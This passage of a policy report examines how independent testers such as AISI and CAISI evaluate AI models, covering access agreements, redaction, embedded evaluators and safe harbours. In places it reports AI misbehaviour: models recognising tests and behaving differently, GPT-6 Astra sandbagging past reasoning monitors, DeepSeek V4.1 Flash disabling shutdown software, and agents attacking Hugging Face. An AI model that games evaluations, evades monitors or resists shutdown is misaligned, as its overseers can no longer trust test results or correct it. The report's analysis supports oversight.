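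No title or summary on the list names a Gemini model, although Google DeepMind has a research agreement with AISI and says that AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI may have found nothing remarkable, or it may have included the results in reports on several models. A parliamentary committee could ask which explanation is correct.

The United States has far fewer public reports to count. The American centre co-wrote the two reports of 2024 and the assessment of Kimi K3, and has published assessments of other Chinese models. Most of the evaluations it had completed by May 2026 led to no public report. OpenAI disclosed the centre's best-known discovery about an American product, the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, on its own website after fixing them.

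### The halt in American reports

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other White House officials told CAISI, the American centre, to stop publishing model assessments while the government put that month's executive order into effect, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results within the government. White House officials had also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements until the order was complete.

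The officials reportedly gave no reason other than putting the order into effect. The order gave security agencies a larger role in judging models, and some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over the process. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross's work. Some analysts expected the new arrangement to produce less public information, since a civilian agency can share its findings more freely than a security agency.

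The developers do not appear to have asked for the halt. OpenAI had been telling officials how important CAISI was and urging them to preserve its powers. The case differs from industry capture, but a disclosure rate of zero has the same effect whoever imposes it. If the centre examines a model and publishes nothing, the public should still put the chance of a flaw at 20%, however thorough the examination was.

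The one visible exception to the halt was the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which AISI published in late July. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the centre was still not publishing its research. The centre had no permanent director and about an eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, though others hoped the move would bring the centre more attention and money.

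### Models that recognise a test

Even a completely independent tester can publish only the flaws that appear during its tests. Suppose a tester would normally find and publish 70% of serious flaws, but half the flawed models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The disclosure rate falls to 35%, and the chance that a model with a clean result has a serious flaw rises from 7% to 14%. Giving the tester legal powers or a better contract would not bring the disclosure rate back to 70%.

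Models have become good at working out where they are. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught by the systems that monitor its reasoning. This shows that Astra has the ability, but not that it would use it unprompted. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning traces, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

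Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying its target was simulated, so some of the attacks AISI counted might not have happened in a real system. That would break the assumption of no false alarms. If a tester with a disclosure rate of 0.7 also published warnings about one in ten sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would rise only slightly, from 7.0% to 7.7%. But an adverse finding would no longer be conclusive, because only 64% of the models that received one would have a serious flaw.

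Souly and colleagues doubt that this explains all of Astra's behaviour. It sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to have found nonexistent mistakes in the simulation. In one case it decided that a 64-character string was fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The researchers suggest that such statements may have been excuses for the attacks rather than their cause.

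## Access agreements that protect what a tester may publish

A tester can find a serious flaw and still be unable to publish it, because developers usually share models and documents on condition that the tester keeps them confidential. A better agreement would settle in advance what the tester may examine, how long it has, and what it may tell the public. But as long as access is voluntary, the developer has to be willing to sign that agreement and later renew it.

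Governments have disclosed few of the terms of their own access agreements. The best public evidence comes from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with embedded evaluators in autumn 2026. Embedded evaluators are outside groups whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

### From the September pledges to signed terms

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September, with the industry under scrutiny, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and spoke of "employee-like access", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

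Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. In a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

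The Reuters report, which BNN Bloomberg also ran on 13 October as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), relied on two anonymous people familiar with the talks. They said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on.

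Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted no approval rights over the full text of reports and would only redact confidential information. This denial is weaker than it seems, because a company that decides what counts as confidential has a good deal of editorial control.

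Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares two of these arrangements with a pilot that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI before the pledges.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
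|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | Broad summary only | Anthropic has no veto | Independent conclusions |
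| Grounds for redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Telling readers about redactions | Not independently | Yes, and METR may dispute them | Yes, and Apollo may explain their effect |

The last row shows the clearest improvement. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from the public summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

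### Scope, time and methods

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six employees at Anthropic have office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture, meaning their internal design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architecture might leak through evaluators who also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it when the stakes justify it.

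OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, all about "subversion", a model working covertly against its developer's intentions. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged subversion, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce will study whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to look at how OpenAI uses the results in release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

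Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time.

Some limits on scope are sensible, because six people can't examine a whole company in four months. But if the developer has to agree to every question, a tester can report truthfully on one training run while a worse one goes unexamined. Letting the tester choose its methods doesn't solve this. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments at OpenAI, but for now only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

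A minimum testing time also needs careful wording. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited time, access and information. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

An access agreement that sets a number of days should start the count only when the tester has the material it needs. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A strict two-day limit would have left them with incomplete records.

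### What the developer may remove

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier still need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the second tier can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and much more access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This arrangement lets Anthropic learn whether a new partner can keep secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing.

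When a developer cannot veto publication, the grounds for redaction matter most. Anthropic may insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. That wording leaves more room for redaction, because information can be both unfavourable and confidential. If Apollo discovered that a secret training method had taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could legitimately have the method removed from the report, which would make the conclusion much harder for readers to judge.

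Some redactions matter little. In reply to a question about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato wrote that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

METR's November 2026 analysis of Anthropic lost more to redaction. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that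 this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would help others go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

This work was separate from the embedded programme, so its terms may have differed. The main conclusion survived, but readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind it. That conclusion also wasn't an especially hard test of Anthropic's tolerance, since investors in a company about to sell shares may like to hear that the company is speeding up.

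The right to disclose redactions doesn't help much when a developer leaves evidence out of its report from the start. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions there. But the section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

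Developers can also influence a report without removing facts. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their drafting and editing had been influenced by a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A redaction clause can't prevent that kind of caution. If evaluators published the developer's comments alongside the final report, readers could at least see what changes the developer had requested.

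### How Apollo's terms would work

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, its researchers may speak to people whom OpenAI has approved and may suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

If an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It can look for records, and if it finds the gap in the logs, it has established the fact independently and can report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that Apollo can rely on in public. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it still may not publish what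 the engineer said.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. Engineers can misremember, and they may talk more freely if a casual remark won't appear in a public report. OpenAI also can't keep a refusal secret, which gives it some reason to attest to true statements. But readers who learn of a refusal can't tell whether the engineer described a serious lapse or was mistaken.

The next table shows how five kinds of adverse fact could stay partly or wholly hidden.

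| Adverse fact | Obstacle | What Apollo may still publish |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a training run outside the agreement | Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods | The limits of its scope |
| A lapse known only to an unapproved employee | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk | The restriction on interviews |
| A lapse that an approved employee describes but no available record shows | OpenAI can decline to attest to it | The refusal and its effect on the conclusions |
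| A flaw visible only in data that OpenAI withholds | Security, intellectual property or technical difficulty | The questions it could not assess |
| A flaw that Apollo proves with confidential evidence | OpenAI can have the evidence redacted | The conclusion and the effect of the redaction |

The public learns of the adverse finding only in the last case. In the first two, Apollo may never learn there was anything to find. Its right to describe the limits of its work is still valuable, because readers who know those limits will trust a clean result less. A short statement that OpenAI "allowed an independent assessment" would not have that effect.

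### The OpenAI dismissals

An employee's willingness to talk also depends on what happened to colleagues who did. On 1 October, six weeks before the agreement with Apollo, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

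All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety, and some of their posts criticized OpenAI. They wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its advisory bodies, urging the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking about risks, and later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

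OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not say what the breach was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports the BBC's understanding that safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissals, but gives no source for it.

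The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A developer has good reason to punish employees who share secrets without permission, and OpenAI said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. But even if the dismissals were fair, an engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did can't be sure what she may safely tell an evaluator. The list of approved employees partly solves this by making some conversations clearly permissible, but it doesn't help an employee outside the list who has seen something alarming.

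A better clause would list the subjects any employee may discuss with the evaluator, allow private interviews, and forbid the developer from punishing anyone for taking part. METR had proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its terms. Korbak argued in November that embedded auditing would fail unless auditors got the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

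### Conflicts of interest and payment

Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to another. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole evaluation organisations rather than just individuals, it would make each organisation more dependent on a single developer, in a field with few evaluators.

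Under METR's terms with Anthropic, the embedded team has signed binding agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. METR already had strict confidentiality habits, such as using codenames like "playful-panda" for unreleased models, even in conversations between people who both know which model it is (METR, *How We Protect Confidential Information*, 2026).

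Payment creates a different conflict of interest. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said it had sometimes paid private consultants for evaluations but had never made payment depend on their findings. Those terms prevent the developer from buying a particular result, but a consultant may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose her the next job.

METR avoids fees and relies on donations. It reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore withdraw valuable support, even if it had never paid METR.

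Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they test. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no part of the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to jointly developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have declined. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

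Taxpayers, not the tested companies, fund AISI and its American counterpart, but their dependence on those companies for access is still a problem. Even secure funding and a permanent place inside the company don't guarantee that evaluators will be tough. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and at the New York Fed some of those examiners became deferential to the banks despite their legal powers.

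### What governments have disclosed

The public now knows more about what Apollo may say about OpenAI than about what the two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, may say. CAISI's May 2026 announcement gave no rules on review and redaction, and outsiders can learn little more from the public terms of AISI's arrangements.

The access arrangements for the first joint British and American test did not keep every weakness private. The testers reported that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "answers that should have been prevented" when they used jailbreaks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic could have removed that sentence, or whether it removed others.

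The institutes could publish the clauses in their access agreements on review, redaction and delay without revealing anything about a model. Readers could then compare a report with the rules that governed it. A developer that objected would have to explain why the public shouldn't know what its tester is free to say. But a contract with a developer would not protect an institute from its own government, and no publication clause would have stopped the White House from halting CAISI's reports in June 2026.

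### When the agreement runs out

A contract can oblige a developer to keep cooperating until it expires, but not to sign another. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, a tester whose approval brought modest benefits could publish 10% of serious flaws before the developer preferred not to cooperate. A contract with a large enough penalty for withdrawal would raise that limit to 100%, but the limit would fall back to 10% when the contract expired. A tester that wanted a second contract might therefore publish as little during the first as it would with no protection.

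METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how a tester can limit what it publishes even when the written terms are good. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see private evidence. They could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Yet the report acknowledges "efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies". A reader commenting on the report writes that METR also admits in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time and that it held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions.

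Longer contracts would help testers publish what they find. Suppose one AI model in five has a serious flaw, a tester finds 80% of these flaws, and the tester's contract covers the developer's next four models. If the tester publishes everything it finds, it will publish 0.64 flaws on average (4 × 0.2 × 0.8) before the developer can refuse to renew. A tester that publishes only 10% of serious flaws would need to test 32 models to publish as many.

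When the strict tester later loses access, it misses an average of 0.16 flaws per model, or about one for every six models, that it could have reported to the developer for repair. It therefore loses much less by being candid under a contract for four models than under a contract for one, but it still loses access in the end unless something besides the contract deters the developer from refusing further access.

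## Testing released models without the developer's permission

An institute can test most released models without asking the developer for access. Anyone can download a model once its weights are published, and most companies that keep their weights private still sell accounts to the public. An institute that tests models this way has no access agreement to lose, so it can publish what it finds without worrying about renewal. However, it can't start testing until the model is released, and it has to work without the developer's help.

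### Downloaded models and ordinary accounts

Testers have the most freedom when a model's weights are open. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not read the questions, ban the tester or change the model during testing. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

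A tester with an ordinary account sends every question through the developer's computers. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this way in October 2026, running 34 evaluations through the company's public programming interface. It received no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

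Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was still polite about DeepSeek, telling a state newspaper that the evaluation did not mean the group had found "safety problems specific to DeepSeek" (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, from Global Times). A tester with no access to lose may have other reasons for tact, such as future customers or domestic politics.

### Bans, terms of service and computer-misuse law

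Terms of service usually forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, but a tester has to try to bypass them to learn whether they work, and so looks like an attacker to the developer. OpenAI exempted AISI's testers from account bans, but uninvited testers get no such exemption. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned his account, then banned the new ones he opened to continue testing.

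Breaking a company's terms is normally a civil matter, but unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime, and a banned tester who returns under another name may no longer have authorisation. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. A year later the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a test for biased answers might not count as security research. The Act exempts lawful investigations by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but CAISI belongs to a standards agency. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defence for good-faith researchers, though in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was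 looking at creating one.

A developer may also recognise a testing institute from its payment details, its network address or a sudden run of questions about toxins. The developer could then apply stricter filters to that account or serve it a more cautious version of the model. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this to a testing institute. An institute could check for it by sending the same questions from several unconnected accounts and comparing the answers, but a public body needs clear rules about when it may hide its identity.

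Disguising an account doesn't always work, either. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* describes a video creator in Chengdu who hid his location and paid through an intermediary to use Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Anthropic kept blocking his accounts.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that rules meant to stop misuse were also deterring honest researchers, who feared losing their accounts or being sued. They asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for such work. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting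 the proposal.

Because a criminal can also claim to be doing research, the paper proposed that someone other than the developer help decide which claims to accept. Universities or a public research programme could vouch for researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts the company had closed. Vetting ought to be easy for a government institute like AISI, since its identity is not seriously in doubt.

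In their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each developer for receiving the reports, and a centre to pass them on to everyone affected. The centre matters because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so if a tester tells only OpenAI, Google's customers may remain exposed.

In 2023 researchers found that when they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to repeat a word endlessly, it began to produce passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later. An institute could announce a similar publication deadline for every developer, whether or not the developer cooperates. Developers would have time to fix flaws, and the institute would not have to decide each time whether to risk offending one.

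Adoption of safe harbours has been patchy. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, but the exact scope remained unclear. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 that its customers can choose to adopt. The European Union's 2025 code of practice asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. The code is voluntary and leaves developers to assess which evaluators qualify.

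American lawmakers have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused researchers a copyright exemption for testing generative AI, partly because their main obstacles came from companies' control over accounts rather than from copyright law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. The state's frontier AI law of September 2025 protected whistleblowers but gave outside testers no safe harbour.

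A company that promises not to ban testers is still granting access voluntarily. It can withdraw the promise after an unfavorable report, and only a statute would remove that risk.

### What the tester gives up

The biggest disadvantage of testing without permission is that the tester can't examine a model before release, when the developer can still fix a flaw without exposing anyone to it. The tester also loses the engineers' help and, if the model is closed, access to the version without safeguards. It can't test internal models, and it can't buy access to a model released only to selected customers, as Mythos 5.1 was.

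Without the developer's permission, a tester can still examine everything an ordinary user or attacker would meet. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, worked on the public version. If a model's weights are open, the tester can also remove its refusals, as any criminal with enough skill could. CAISI chose not to do this to GLM-5.2, so its safeguard results measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 but made no special effort to draw out the model's abilities, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

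Testing a model without its developer's cooperation may still require help from other developers. CAISI compared the capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The versions of the American models it used had their outer safeguards switched off, unlike the public versions. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped cooperating, CAISI could still test Z.ai's models, but it would have a poorer idea of how far they were behind the American ones.

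### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind in September 2025. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines rather than using the company's service. The table compares that evaluation with four later ones.

| Model and date of report | Compared with | Tests | Main results |
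|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Behind on almost every benchmark; R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | 8 benchmarks and a censorship test | Behind in cyber and software; ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test; heavily censored in Chinese |
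| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, others | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older; never refused to develop exploits |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with AISI | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | An exploit benchmark and a simulated network | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |

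In the first evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, objected that the comparison used the companies' prices for online access, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. It added that DeepSeek had since released newer versions and cut its prices by more than half.

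When CAISI compared safeguards in July 2026, it left on the filters around the American models but tested GLM-5.2 without any. That is a fair comparison for a business deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which would get no filters either. It doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own service is, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results. The same caution applies to the 94% figure for DeepSeek.

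Kimi K3 was a different case because UK AISI and CAISI tested it before its weights were public. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the institutes reported on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not say how the institutes got access, but it says that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of its overall cyber skill on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

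Public weights also let testers check one another's results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on short cybersecurity tasks. CAISI reached the same conclusion with different tests. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 did only as well as the older Opus 4.5. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests, which is impossible for pre-deployment tests of a closed model.

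### Independence or easy targets

Every evaluation of a named model on CAISI's publication list since the centre took that name in June 2025 appears to concern a Chinese model. These evaluations continued after the White House halted reports in June 2026. Besides the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the centre produced a report on GLM-5.2 in July, and its list also has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

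CAISI has good reasons to examine these models. The administration's AI Action Plan directed it to do so, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use them, often in ways that are hard to track. But a harsh report on DeepSeek is weak evidence of CAISI's independence from American developers, because an institute afraid of OpenAI would have published the same report. CAISI had no access agreement with DeepSeek to lose, and DeepSeek's American competitors had no reason to complain.

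Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the 2025 report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI still went on to publish results favorable to Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two months later it reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. These reports are good evidence that the staff measure honestly, since we would expect reports written to please Lutnick to keep finding that Chinese models were worse value and less secure. However, the choice of models is still one-sided.

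A full report on OpenAI's gpt-oss would have been a fairer test of CAISI's independence. CAISI didn't need permission to write one, because OpenAI has published the model's weights, and CAISI used the model as a comparison in 2025. If the report had been unflattering, OpenAI could have responded by withholding its next closed model from testing, a risk that the DeepSeek report didn't carry. CAISI could also buy ordinary access to Claude or ChatGPT, test them, and publish the results on the same terms as for DeepSeek.

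### Euro NCAP and hostile carmakers

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates cars for safety, shows how testers can win over an industry without first getting its permission. Its backers included the British and Swedish governments and the international motoring federation. In February 1997 it published crash-test results for seven small cars already on sale. Most did poorly, and the Rover 100 received one star out of four for protecting adults. Manufacturers attacked the programme and claimed its standards were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so that July.

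Rover's sales collapsed, and it stopped making the 100 before the end of the year, although the car was already an old design. Other companies began to design for the test and advertise their stars, and many now pay for Euro NCAP to test their cars. The ratings also had some connection with injuries in real crashes. In a study of Swedish accidents, Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that the risk of severe or fatal injury in car-to-car collisions was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in those with two stars or no rating.

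Car crash testing is the best precedent for an institute that wants to be strict. Manufacturers couldn't stop the first tests, and they came to cooperate with the programme after it had embarrassed them. Buyers made this possible because they could understand a star rating and choose another small car. AI customers have no equally simple rating, and a business that has built its software around one company's model can't switch as easily as a car buyer can.

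### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned the work, hoping to show Europe how clean American diesels were. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, yet both passed the official test in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

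Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned up the emissions controls until the test was over. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The university's independent researchers exposed the discrepancy when they published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that didn't solve them. The company admitted the deception only in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to use their legal power to refuse approval for its next diesels.

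The comparison with AI works best for open weights, because a downloaded model, like a purchased car, is out of its maker's control. It fails for closed models because Volkswagen didn't know that the university was driving its cars, while OpenAI receives every question a tester asks and can change the model overnight. The researchers also had a legal limit to measure against, but there is no agreed number of successful jailbreaks at which an AI model becomes unlawful.

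An AI model can also learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to cheat. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Fangcun saw the same thing in V4.1 Flash and warned that the model might behave differently in normal use. The West Virginia team avoided this problem by driving on real roads. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be studying real customers' conversations, which usually only the developer can see.

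### How it changes the developer's choice

In the earlier model of a developer's choice, testing without permission raises d, the tester's disclosure rate without cooperation. If the tester publishes everything it finds, d is the share of serious flaws that are present in the version it can get, multiplied by the share of those flaws that it finds. The table uses invented values for both shares and otherwise keeps the starting case, including its 10% limit.

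| What the tester can get | Flaws present | Share found | d | Highest rate the developer tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model isn't on sale | 0 | – | 0 | 0.10 |
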